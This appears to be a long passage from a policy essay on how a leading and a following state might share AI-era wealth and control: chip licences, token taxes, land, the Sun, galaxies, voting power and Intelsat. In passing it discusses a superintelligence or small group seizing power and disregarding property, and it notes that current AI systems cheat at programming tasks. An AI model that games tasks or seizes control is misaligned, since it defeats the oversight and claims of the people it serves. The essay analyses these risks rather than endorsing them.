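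A US rule introduced in November 2026 provides a test case. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia's advanced chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import them. Since 19 November, the rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. The Business Times (November 2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to advanced chips outside China.

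A licence requirement still allows access, but makes it depend on a decision in Washington, whatever the terms of the customer's contract with the data centre. The government of the country hosting the data centre could impose the same condition. The American rule also applies to data centres in third countries, so a follower that rents from a friendly neighbour is still exposed to the government that controls the supply of chips. Under an agreement between the leader and the follower, that government would often be the one that owes the compute.

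The danger also exists within countries. Weeks warns that compute credits from private companies could make citizens dependent on those companies, and prefers public legislation and progressive taxes. Trammell and Ho imagine a remedy in which each citizen owns some equipment outright and holds a kill switch for it. A follower could hold such a switch for its 5% of the chips in the leader's data centres. If the leader cut it off, the follower could disable those chips but not use them, and a leader with the other 95% might accept the loss.

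### Metering and token taxes

One clear advantage of compute over living standards as a unit is that companies already count it. Cloud companies record how much computing their customers use because they charge for it. The tax proposal in Irwin and colleagues' paper relies on such records.

One proposal is a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models that governments would collect at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, an AI company would owe 10 cents on $1 of tokens. The tax would apply only to use by final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Small AI companies would also be exempt. The money would go to the country where the customer is, wherever the servers are. A follower country with no AI industry could therefore levy the tax on its own, without relying on a leader to keep a promise.

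Tokens are hard to count reliably. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on how each company splits text. A company that wants to pay less tax could under-report its counts, run a cheaper model than the one it bills for, or misstate how many hidden tokens a model produces while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the counts from outside. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard rate based on average use of that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the company's systems directly. They concede that nobody has solved the first two steps, so for now every audit would need access to the company's systems, which companies resist to protect their secrets. Companies that run open models on their own machines would escape the cloud providers' checks.

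A tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill is also a tax on revenue. Like any sales tax, it is practical because invoices are in money. A true quantity tax would charge a fixed amount per token, which would soon become absurd. If prices kept falling 97% a year, a charge equal to 10% of today's price would be more than three times next year's price.

Irwin and colleagues seriously consider taxing operations, which may be easier to audit, and they would be happy to combine this with a token tax. But they object that operations track value badly. In the website example, the tax would halve although the customer received the same thing. Tokens have a milder version of the same fault because a meter records only their quantity, and a few hundred tokens of good medical advice can be worth more than a million tokens of discarded code.

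A token tax would raise little for a follower too. Suppose its consumers spend 20 a year on the leader's AI. A 10% tax raises 2, and if the companies pass the tax on in higher prices, the follower's own citizens pay most of it. To raise the 250 that a 5% share of world output would bring, those consumers would have to spend 2,500, ten times the follower's entire income under that deal. Even a small tax may provoke the leader, as when the United States threatened tariffs after European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries adopt the token tax together, because a large market is harder to threaten.

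## Energy, land and resources in space

A fixed grant of chips shrinks as a share of the total because factories keep making more chips. Nobody can make much more land, so a state that holds 5% of the world's land today will still hold 5% after output has grown fiftyfold. The Sun's energy and the galaxies within reach are limited too. Dividing a resource whose total doesn't grow requires no growth forecast, and the payer can't dilute the recipient's share by building more. The share's future value depends on how much people come to want the resource.

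### Land

As AI makes most goods cheaper, people may spend what they save on things that stay scarce, and the prices of those things would rise. Land is the most familiar example. Trammell's list of goods that might permanently hold back growth includes natural resources used in production, restricted road lanes, cleared flight paths for private jets, the human touch, beaches and historical artefacts.

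In the earlier example, a fixed payment of $12,000 a year continues for 25 years while total money spending rises 3.4-fold. Suppose that land's share of all income also rises from 5% to 20%. Income from land then rises 3.4 × 4, or about 13.5-fold, and the average rent of a hectare rises just as much because the amount of land hasn't changed. The payment now rents about 7% as much land as before, although it buys 208 times as much of everything on average. If the central bank had kept prices stable instead, the payment would rent about 1/2,800 as much land as at the start.

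A follower that owned land would be protected against this. If it owns a fifth of the world's land and land's share of income rises to 20%, its land earns 200 out of a world output of 5,000, almost as much as the 250 it would get from a 5% share of everything. If land's share stays at 5%, the same land earns 50.

Land's share depends on how easily other things can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5, a 1% rise in the relative price of land leads people to use only 0.5% less of it relative to other inputs. If the supply of everything except land grows by a factor *G* and σ stays constant, the ratio of land income to all other income changes by a factor of

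*G*^((1 − σ)/σ)

When σ is below 1, the exponent is positive and land's share rises as other things become abundant. When σ is above 1, land's share falls. In the table, land's share starts at 5% and the other inputs grow fiftyfold.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Land's share of world income | Income from a fifth of the land, as a share of world income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 22% | 4.4% |
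| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.15% |

A fifth of the land matches a 5% share of world output only if land's share of output reaches 25%. It may not rise that far. Farm rents made up a large part of Britain's national income in the eighteenth century and make up very little of it now, because machinery, fertiliser and imports reduced the need for local farmland. Land may also stay cheap in the early years of an AI boom. Trammell cites work by Davidson and Hadshar, who argue that robots could multiply extremely fast before natural resources limited their growth. A follower that receives land might therefore wait decades for the rents.

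Land is easy to measure and well suited to taxation. Surveyors can map it, owners can't move it abroad, and a tax on the rent of bare land doesn't reduce the amount of land. According to *The Intelligence Dividend* (Valenti, 2026), Altman's published plan to pay every adult $13,500 a year would tax land as well as company shares. But hectares differ enormously in value. A treaty that promised 5% of the world's land by area could be satisfied with desert, so it would have to promise 5% of the land's rental value and specify who assesses that value. Land inside the leader's borders also stays subject to the leader's courts and police.

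### Energy use as a yardstick

Trammell recommends tracking energy consumption to see how quickly people use up the "cosmic endowment", all the matter and energy that humanity could ever reach. Stars burn their fuel only once, and every machine or mind needs energy to run. A joule is also the same amount of energy in 2026 as in 2500, so energy use can be compared over time without weighing different goods, such as horses and antibiotics, against each other.

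Energy is a poor guide to value today. Valenti proposes that large AI data centres pay a few dollars per megawatt-hour into a public fund. At full size, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which houses chips for OpenAI, would have a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts and use nine to ten terawatt-hours a year. At $2 per megawatt-hour, the levy would raise $18–20 million a year. The campus's electricity bill would be around half a billion dollars a year, and its compute contracts reportedly run to tens of billions a year. A follower entitled to 5% of the electricity would receive power worth about $25 million a year, whereas 5% of the compute would be worth $1 billion if all of it sold for $20 billion.

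Valenti expects charges of $2–5 per megawatt-hour to raise $1 billion to $5 billion a year worldwide by 2030. Divided among Americans, that is $3 to $15 each a year.

Valenti still prefers to charge for electricity because its use is hard to hide. The utility has already installed the meter, and nobody can move a finished campus. At Abilene, one operator held the electricity account while xAI considered the site and left, Oracle and OpenAI shelved an expansion, and Microsoft leased some of the remaining capacity. Valenti would count all of a company's sites together so that companies couldn't avoid the charge by building many sites just under the proposed threshold of 25 megawatts. The rate has to stay low because companies could build the next campus in another country. To raise large sums, Valenti relies on a share of very large profits, with thresholds set as fractions of world output,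 much as in the Windfall Clause.

Energy and value may become more closely linked in the long run. A megawatt-hour currently produces more AI output every year because engineers keep improving chips and software. If technology ever came close to its physical limits, the only way to compute more would be to use more energy, and a 5% share of energy would then be close to a 5% share of all possible thinking and production. An agreement signed now would have to last a very long time for its parties to benefit from that.

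### A slice of the Sun for everyone

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly all of which escapes into space. A proposal published in 2026 would entitle each person on Earth to one nine-billionth of this output. Each share would be about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 2,000 times the world's current energy use.

Nobody could use a whole slice on Earth. The sunlight that reaches the planet amounts to about four slices, so using one on the ground would release about a quarter as much heat as Earth gets from the Sun. People would instead rent their slices to companies that collect sunlight in space. Each holder would post a price in a central register. A company that collected less than its owners' slices would pay nothing. If it collected more, the register would match it with the cheapest slice still available, and the company would have 30 days to pay that slice's owner. Inspectors could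 check compliance fairly easily, because solar panels have to face the Sun, which makes them hard to hide.

The rent would be close to zero for a long time. World energy use today is about 1/2,000 of a single slice, so nine billion holders would compete for very few customers and drive the price down to almost nothing. Rent would become substantial only when collectors wanted nearly all the Sun's light. That would take about 1,000 years if energy use grew 3% a year, 117 years at 30% a year, and 44 years even at one doubling a year, the cap on economic growth in *AI 2040*.

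The register could set a minimum price so that holders earned something sooner, but that would slow the first builders, who would be making energy cheaper for everyone. The proposal includes the caveat that it could do more harm than good until space is far more developed. Holders would have a claim on income in the distant future, which would not replace wages.

The plan also needs rules that the basic entitlement leaves out. A swarm of collectors could block light heading for Earth, and collectors in tight orbits would shade those further out. Providing for new people is harder. If each newborn gets an equal slice, everyone else's slice shrinks, and a future person who could run as software might make a million copies of themselves to claim a million slices. Fixing the number of slices at signing would stop this, but later generations would then depend on inheritance.

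Dividing the Sun per head ignores present wealth. A follower with a third of the world's people would get a third of the Sun, but only 5% of output under the leader's offer. The leader therefore has little reason to agree to this division unless it cares much more about the next few decades than about the next few centuries.

### The space plan in *AI 2040*

The Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, and some investors already talk about owning whole galaxies. Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of the investment firm Situational Awareness, said he is saving to buy them.

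The AI Futures Project lists its Space Governance Plan for *AI 2040* under "Speculative Analysis". In the scenario's epilogue, everyone receives tradable claims on resources beyond the solar system. The plan considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, and it suggests setting aside a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. Critics think people could easily game that reward. Probes sent to settle other star systems might have to carry a superintelligent guard to stop the settlers from seizing what belongs to others.

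An equal division would give each person roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that many people would sell their shares, because all the money on Earth could buy out only a small minority of holders. But with a tenth of the world's wealth, which now totals about $500 trillion, buyers could offer each of eight billion people about $6,000. That is several years' income in the poorest countries, and a sick person could use it to pay a doctor, whereas no probe would reach their galaxies for millions of years. Many people would probably sell cheaply, and ownership of most of the reachable universe would then depend on how wealth is distributed today.

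A claim on a galaxy also differs from a claim on a field because settlers born in the galaxy would be subject to its owner, who would in effect be a government. The scenario forbids slavery and torture everywhere. It acknowledges that a superintelligence may need to think hard to define those words precisely, since it would first have to settle which experiences count as suffering. Some readers worry that religious groups would order their AI systems to keep them and their descendants faithful for ever. A defender of the plan replied that settlers could have a right to leave, and that letting people live by their own beliefs has worked better than fighting wars over them.

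### What a galaxy might cost

Dividing everything people own by the number of reachable galaxies gives a ceiling on the price of a galaxy. The part of the universe that probes could still reach contains about as much ordinary matter as 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way. If people bid everything they own, each galaxy would sell for about $25,000. If they bid only the $260 trillion or so that they could readily invest, the price would be about $13,000. Average wealth is about $60,000 a person, enough to buy at least two.

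The price might also have a floor of $250 a galaxy, which would put the whole universe at 1% of the world's wealth. If a few buyers took it all for less, a later government would probably call the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the buyers' probes. That gives a range from $250 to $25,000 a galaxy.

These prices are in today's money, but the sale would happen much later, so they assume that a buyer's savings grow as fast as the world's wealth in the meantime. If the auction took place after 25 years in which total wealth rose 1,160-fold in money terms, as total spending did in the earlier example with 2% inflation, someone who had put $25,000 into an account paying 5% a year could buy about 1/340 of a galaxy. Owners of fast-growing AI companies would do far better, and if most people could not buy such assets, very few would end up with even one galaxy. The estimate also assumes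 that people want galaxies. Many would rather spend their money on Earth, which would lower the price for everyone else.

In the running example, if wealth were divided the same way as output, the follower would have about 5% of it and could buy about a billion galaxies. Its people might find that absurdly generous if they counted the galaxies, or a permanent defeat if they looked at their share.

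### Galaxies as unequal lots

A unit works best when its pieces are interchangeable, but galaxies differ greatly in their distance from us. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a message and its reply take 5 million years. The farthest reachable galaxies are billions of light-years away. By the time a probe arrived at one, the expansion of the universe would prevent its signals from ever reaching an owner on Earth. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, seven in eight reachable galaxies lie more than halfway to the edge of the reachable region. A lottery would therefore give most people remote galaxies and very few people nearby ones.

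Dividing space by number of galaxies would suit someone who wants as many happy lives as possible to exist and doesn't care where, but it would be unfair to someone who wants to visit, trade or exchange messages.

An auction in which everyone has the same number of bidding points can divide energy, land and resources in space. Prices rise until each lot has one buyer. Every bidder had enough points to buy any other bidder's lots, so nobody prefers someone else's lots to their own.

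Suppose two bidders with 100 points each are dividing one near galaxy and nine far ones. Ann values the near galaxy as much as twelve far ones, while Ben values all ten equally. At a price of 100 points for the near galaxy and about 11 for each of the others, Ann buys the near one and Ben buys the other nine. Ann gets 57% of the total value by her own valuation (12 out of 21), and Ben gets 90% by his. If they had halved every galaxy, each would have received 50%.

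The gain comes from differences in what people want. If Ben had also cared mainly about the near galaxy, its price would have risen towards 200 points and the two would have had to share it. Giving everyone equal points matters as much as the auction. If people bid money instead, a follower with 5% of the world's wealth would have 5% of the bidding power.

A simpler method is to divide the sky into sectors with Earth at the centre, like slices of an orange. Each sector would contain a similar mix of near and far galaxies, and probes could travel outwards without crossing anyone else's territory. This would work well for dividing billions of distant galaxies among a few states, but not for dividing Andromeda, which falls in one sector, or for dividing galaxies among nine billion people, whose sectors would contain about two each.

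### Whether more galaxies mean more life

One argument against dividing galaxies very unequally is that their owners would need the energy to stay alive. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and usable energy ultimately limits how long any mind can keep thinking. On this view, an owner of one galaxy would live only a thousandth as long as an owner of a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when AI arrived.

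The stars of a galaxy like the Milky Way will release something like 10⁵⁵ joules. If someone could store that energy, it would supply a person using 10 kilowatts, about what an American uses today, for roughly 3 × 10⁴³ years. A thousand galaxies would supply that person for a thousand times as long. Nobody knows whether a person, or even ordinary matter, can last that long, and a person may value the last stretch of such a life less than the first million years.

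Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* treats the worry as a distraction. It argues that because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, the worst case even in a future run by oligarchs is owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies. A Sun-like star would light that moon for billions of years.

That is good news for anyone who would be content with a moon, though it depends on a gift that no recipient could enforce. It would not satisfy people whose wants rise in proportion to resources. A negotiator would need to know which kind of party they were dealing with before offering a moon.

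### Whether present claims would survive

*On owning galaxies* describes property rights as entries in government databases that people already routinely ignore, and argues that these rights are always backed by power and violence. A superintelligence that overthrew the present balance of power would have no reason to honour the entries.

Defenders offer two replies. The more conventional is that AI systems might keep following their makers' written instructions, such as to serve users and obey national law. A company's chief executive could not easily rewrite those instructions in secret, because safety staff, shareholders and officials would object. Policymakers would then ask obedient superintelligences for advice, and the present legal order could survive because nobody had time to replace it. Sceptics answer that today's systems still cheat at programming tasks, so their makers have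 not yet shown that they can reliably get AI to follow a set of rules. Sceptics also doubt that a chief executive who had staffed the company with allies would meet much resistance.

The other reply assumes that a small group does seize control. Its members would disagree about what to do with the universe, and they might divide it among themselves and build the next generation of AI to enforce the borders. Galaxies would then have owners, but only within the group. Ordinary shareholders would have no obvious place in that bargain, since a group strong enough to take over the world would have little reason to give outsiders a share. One defender of this scenario puts the probability that superintelligence does not respect property at all above 90%.

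An old example supports the sceptics. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the lands outside Europe that they expected to discover. France, England and the Netherlands had not signed, and they built colonies on both sides of the line once they had the ships. Spain and Portugal largely respected each other's claims for a long time, so the agreement had some effect, but it constrained only those who had a reason to keep it.

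A title deed in space has no value if the leader's most powerful AI systems would disregard it. A follower that wants a share of space should therefore care more about those systems' instructions, and about whether its own experts may inspect them, than about the register of claims.

### Enforcement across light-years

Even an honoured claim needs protection from other settlers. Forethought cites the researcher Kevin Kohler's point that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so one government could police all the planets. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star. Claims beyond the solar system are therefore a different kind of asset from claims within it, and a drafter should not put both under a single percentage.

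Beyond the solar system, the main danger is that someone else gets there first. If a star is easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first keeps it, even if someone else legally owns it. Everyone would then have a reason to launch early and burn fuel on faster probes, which wastes the resources they are racing for. Forethought calls this burning the cosmic commons.

Because punishment would come millions of years too late, Forethought wants to put a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe that leaves the solar system. The guard would have to:

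- remain stronger than anything the settlers could build, by monitoring heavy industry and new AI systems;
- stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the guard on board;
- enforce a short code that protects property and forbids acts that could destroy the universe or create vast suffering.

Slow probes without self-replicating machines could go without a guard, since they could not win a race. Otherwise the guard has to be on the first probe, because a guard sent later might never catch up.

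The guards would also create risks. If they were all identical, one bug could undo every claim at once, but varied designs would create more chances for one of them to fail. A bad code could become permanent, and extensive surveillance would make the future worse for people who value privacy. Forethought suggests switching the guards off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. It would probably oppose the scheme if engineers couldn't guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code.

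Guards could protect a galaxy, but its owner on Earth would still receive no income from it. A person on Earth who leased out Andromeda today would wait at least 5 million years for the first payment. Owners can make money from distant claims only by selling them to someone else on Earth, so these claims cannot replace the yearly transfer of 250 that the follower would use to feed and house its people.

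### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which all the major space powers belong, forbids states from appropriating the Moon or any other part of outer space by any means. An agreement that gave the leader 95% of the asteroids and the follower 5% would be hard to reconcile with this rule. An agreement to split the mining proceeds in the same proportions would be easier to defend, although governments dispute whether a company may own what it mines. Any party can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

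Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos* (2025) reports that the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan license companies to use space resources, while Russia and China defend space as common property. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt at a shared framework, but the major space powers never supported it. No global body has clear authority over space resources, and nobody yet has a viable business bringing them back to Earth for sale.

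On 3 November 2026, President Trump proclaimed that the solar system and everything beyond it were "the province of all humans" and open to a permanent presence by American citizens, consistent with the country's international obligations. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, notes that the proclamation provides no money and directs no agency to act. Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told Smith that "the province of all humans" fits the 1967 Outer Space Treaty but does not make space a global commons in the legal sense. The United States can therefore endorse the phrase without accepting that it owes other countries a share.

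Ternier's *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth* compares two models for sharing nearby resources, both based on existing institutions. James Schwartz proposes mining rights held by states, based on the body that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Ternier tends to favour the rules for mining the deep seabed, under which a company that applies for a site may have to propose an area with room for two mines of equal estimated value. An international authority then chooses one of the two and reserves it for developing countries. The company has a reason to divide the area fairly, because it doesn't know which half it will keep. This solves the problem of unequal lots without an auction. It would suit asteroids or lunar ice, whose contents a mining company can estimate, much better than galaxies.

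A right to resources is of little use to a state that can't reach them. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) considers whether SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular service, and whether the country might then shut rivals out of space. Dominance in space might also break nuclear deterrence, and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build that capability but hold back from using it. Countries that arrived early would also gain lasting advantages, including scarce orbital slots and materials that don't have to be launched from Earth. A lagging country that accepted 5% of the asteroids would also need a right to launches, which the leader could suspend as easily as access to a data centre.

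## Decision rights, and why they are harder to split than consumption

A state that owns a twentieth of the asteroids but needs the leader's permission to launch depends on the leader's decisions. So does a follower that rents chips in the leader's data centres, or waits each year for a transfer from the leader's treasury. Such states might therefore ask for a share of the decisions as well as the proceeds. Decision rights are the power to decide how people use something, including votes, vetoes and the power to appoint those who decide. Income rights are the right to receive what an asset earns, with or without a say in running it.

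Decision rights over advanced AI could cover when a company may release a model, what military work the model may do, and how fast the company may build the next one. They are harder to split than consumption for four reasons. First, a group makes each decision once, for everyone. Second, power over others does not grow with output. Third, votes do not translate evenly into power. Fourth, whoever holds control can revise every other share.

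### One decision for everyone

Two parties can divide a hundred loaves 95 to 5, and what one eats does not change the other's meal. They cannot divide the release of a model that helps people design viruses, because the release affects them both. They could instead divide the decisions, with the follower making 5 in every 100, but decisions differ in importance far more than loaves do. The leader would offer five unimportant ones, and a single release decision might matter more than the other 99 combined.

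Growth makes consumption easier to share, but not power over others. When two parties disagree about a decision that binds both, one gets its way. If the leader prevails in 95 disputes out of 100, the follower prevails in 5, whether world output is 100 or 5,000. Drexler's argument that a large expansion makes a modest share good enough therefore does not carry over to control. A richer follower gains power over its own affairs, since it can build hospitals and power stations without asking anyone, but it gains none over the leader's laboratories, whose decisions may affect it more each year as the models improve.

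### Votes and voting power

In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf showed that the number of votes a party holds can be a poor guide to its power. On the governing board of Nassau County, New York, six members held 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, but none of them could do so with only the smaller members' help, so the member with 21 votes could never change a result.

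The Banzhaf index measures this. List every combination of voters whose votes add up to enough to win. A voter is critical to a winning combination if the rest would lose without it. If voter *i* is critical to *sᵢ* combinations, its index is

*βᵢ* = *sᵢ* / Σ*sⱼ*

which is its share of all the cases in which some voter is critical. Suppose three parties hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51.

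| Winning combination | Votes | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | only the 50 |

The party with 50 votes is critical three times and the others once each, so the indices are 60%, 20% and 20%. The party with 49 votes has exactly as much power as the party with 1, because either can supply the one vote the largest party needs, and the two together are one vote short of winning.

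In the running example, the leader might offer the follower 5% of the votes along with 5% of output. Under majority rule those votes give the follower no power, since the leader wins every motion alone. Under unanimity the follower has a veto and a power index of 50%, the same as the leader's. No other threshold gives a result in between, because the follower has no power when a motion needs 95 or fewer of the 100 votes and can block any motion that needs more.

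Intermediate results appear only when more parties vote, and then they depend on how the others group themselves.

| Who holds the other 95% of votes | Votes needed | Follower's index |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | Majority | 0 |
| One leader | All | 50% |
| 19 independent parties with 5% each | Majority | 5% |
| A million small holders who vote independently | Majority | Nearly 100% |

In the last case the small holders' votes almost cancel out, so the follower's 5% settles nearly every motion. That result depends on the index counting all combinations of votes equally, as if each voter tossed a coin. Real shareholders often agree with one another or follow the management's advice, and a 5% holder then has much less power. A follower should therefore ask who else will vote, and with whom, before it bargains over its percentage.

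### Control over what the contract leaves out

The follower might try to do without votes by having every important decision written into the agreement. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and John Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), studied what happens when nobody can foresee all those decisions. They define owning an asset as having residual control over it, which is the right to decide whatever the contract does not cover.

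Suppose the follower could spend 60 to rebuild its hospitals around the leader's medical AI, producing benefits worth 100. The contract fixes the price of the present model, but then a better model arrives that nobody could have described at signing, and the hospitals need it. The leader can refuse to supply it, so the two bargain over the 100. If they split it evenly, the follower receives 50 after already spending 60, a loss of 10. A follower that expects this does not rebuild the hospitals, and the two sides together miss a net gain of 40.

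If the follower had its own copy of the model and the right to develop it, it could keep the whole 100 and would go ahead. But the leader would earn less from improving the model and might invest less in it. Grossman and Hart conclude that ownership should go to the party whose investment matters most. In Hart and Moore's model, giving two parties a veto over the same asset is worse than giving control to either of them, because each must then bargain with the other for the return on its investment. Later economists have found exceptions, but the result is a reason to be wary of requiring unanimity to make up for the follower's lack of votes.

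The theory assumes that courts will enforce the terms the parties wrote. Courts may not do so between states, and then whoever holds control can revise those terms too. A leader that writes its own tax law and accounting rules can shrink the base of a percentage share, and it can suspend chip licences or launches. Alaska's governor did something similar within one country by vetoing half of a dividend that a legal formula had already set. A follower with 5% of the money, however, cannot use it to change who decides unless the leader is willing to sell control. A point of control is therefore worth more than a point of income, and a party that gives up control for income should ask for extra income to cover the risk that the terms will be revised.

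### Whether a bargain over control can last

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Suppose a leader and a follower dispute control of an AI system worth 1. The leader would win a war with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.7 to the leader and 0.1 to the follower, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the leader between 0.7 and 0.9.

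Fearon offers three explanations for why rational states might still fail to reach such a deal. They may hide their strength or bluff about it, they may be unable to commit to the deal, or the issue may be indivisible, so that no division falls within the range both sides would accept. Control of a single AI system seems to be indivisible in this sense. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains much, because states can usually link one issue to another, pay compensation, take turns or draw lots.

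Robert Powell went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose the two sides draw lots, with an 80% chance that the leader gets the system. The draw is worth 0.8 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower, more than either could expect from war, so an indivisible prize does not rule out a deal. But whoever loses the draw has nothing, and could expect 0.7 from attacking if it is the leader or 0.1 if it is the follower. Either loser would rather fight than accept the result, so the lottery works only if both sides can bind themselves beforehand. Side payments have the same problem, because the leader could take the system, promise the follower 0.2 and then stop paying.

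A growing lead makes this worse. Suppose control yields 1 a year for ever, and the parties discount the future so that the whole stream is worth 10. If the follower fights today, it has a 20% chance of gaining permanent control. That chance is worth 2, or 1.5 after subtracting the 0.5 that each side loses in a war. A year from now the leader will be certain to win any war, so it will have no reason to keep a promise to share. The most it can credibly offer the follower is this year's entire yield, 1. Since 1 is less than 1.5, the follower fights. Both sides would have done better with a lasting 80–20 split, which would have given them 8 and 2 instead of 7.5 and 1.5.

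Powell's argument weakens the objection that the parties cannot divide decisions, but only where promises are reliable. It also assumes that a gamble is worth its average outcome, and a government may reasonably refuse to toss a coin over something it could never win back. The agreement should therefore either slow the growth of the leader's advantage or, before that advantage grows, give the follower something it can keep.

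### How much control each kind of transfer gives

The same problem arises between a government and its citizens. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals for redistribution by how much control over capital they give ordinary people.

| Arrangement | What citizens control | If the companies move abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Payments depend on the givers |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for politicians, who tax and regulate | The state may lose the tax that funds the payment |
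| Public investment fund | The same, and the state also votes as a shareholder | The state still receives dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares and the votes attached to them | Each citizen still receives dividends |
| Universal basic capital with owners' switches | The same, plus a device that can redirect, stop or destroy particular machines | The owner can still stop the machines, if the switch works there |

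Trammell and Ho admit that control has more than one dimension, and that a large public fund under democratic control might change a company's behaviour more than millions of citizens who each hold a few shares. The voting arithmetic supports this, since a single small shareholder's power index is close to zero. Shares can also be non-voting, in which case universal basic capital gives people little besides income.

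The case for the lower rows of the table is based on history. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because factories needed literate workers and brought them together in cities, where they could strike if the elite ignored them. If robots do all the work, a strike does no economic damage, and a government or a group of owners might stop the transfers without fear. If people held switches that could turn the machines off, they could withdraw capital as they once withdrew labour.

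Rich states already support pensioners and others who do not work, which counts against this worry. Trammell and Ho explain that these transfers are stable because rich citizens enforce them on one another. If one cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that make him pay. The others keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped.

This is good evidence that recipients need not produce anything for a transfer to last, but weaker evidence about a world with very few producers. The workers who support today's pensioners expect to grow old themselves. Mutual enforcement also needs many taxpayers, none of them strong enough to defy the rest. If three companies earned most of the national income, the state would have to discipline one of them with money from the other two. Trammell and Ho see why people would want a firmer guarantee. They also mention an arrangement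 in which the owners of robots keep giving because each makes it a condition of co-operating with the others. Nobody proposes to rely on this arrangement, which a shock or a new negotiation among the owners could end.

Switches also have limits as a guarantee. Suppose the follower holds switches for 5% of the leader's machines, which produce 250 a year, and the leader stops a transfer of 250 a year. If the follower destroys the machines, the leader loses roughly as much in the first year as it saved. But if the leader's stock of machines doubles every year, it replaces the missing 5% in about four weeks and goes on saving 250 a year. The threat deters only if the follower also receives switches on new machines as the leader builds them, and a leader that wants to default will not supply those. A general strike is a stronger threat, because wages make up roughly half of national income or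 more and the workers can't be replaced in a month. Trammell and Ho warn that putting destruction devices on vital equipment would be immensely risky if done badly, and offer the idea mainly to show how far control could go.

### Intelsat and votes by usage

Intelsat, the international body that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites, shared control of this strategic technology between a dominant state and its allies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for a joint project to build AGI.

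The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreement in 1964. Members put in capital, paid for the service, received a return on their investment and had free access to the technical data. Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. This measure favoured the United States, because domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted and it had Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with just over 60% of the votes. New members could take no more than 17% between them, and the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

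The allies gained influence because fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, leaving about 31% for the Europeans. If each group voted together, the Banzhaf indices were as follows.

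| Votes needed | United States | Europeans | Canada, Japan and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| American votes plus 12.5% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| American votes plus 8.5%, after 60 days | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The last row has the same indices as the example with 50, 49 and 1 votes. Under the 60-day rule, the three smaller allies had as much power as all of Western Europe, which could delay a launch contract but not block it permanently. In practice members took most decisions unanimously, so the table shows what each side could threaten, not how often it voted.

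Forethought counts Intelsat as a success on its own terms. The network covered every inhabited continent by 1969, five years after the agreement, and a rival Soviet system stayed small. The United States also kept its promise to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the United States could not hold more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. Comsat, the American company that had run Intelsat, handed over management by 1979. Member states privatized Intelsat in 2001, after competition and the end of the Cold War had removed their reasons for running it.

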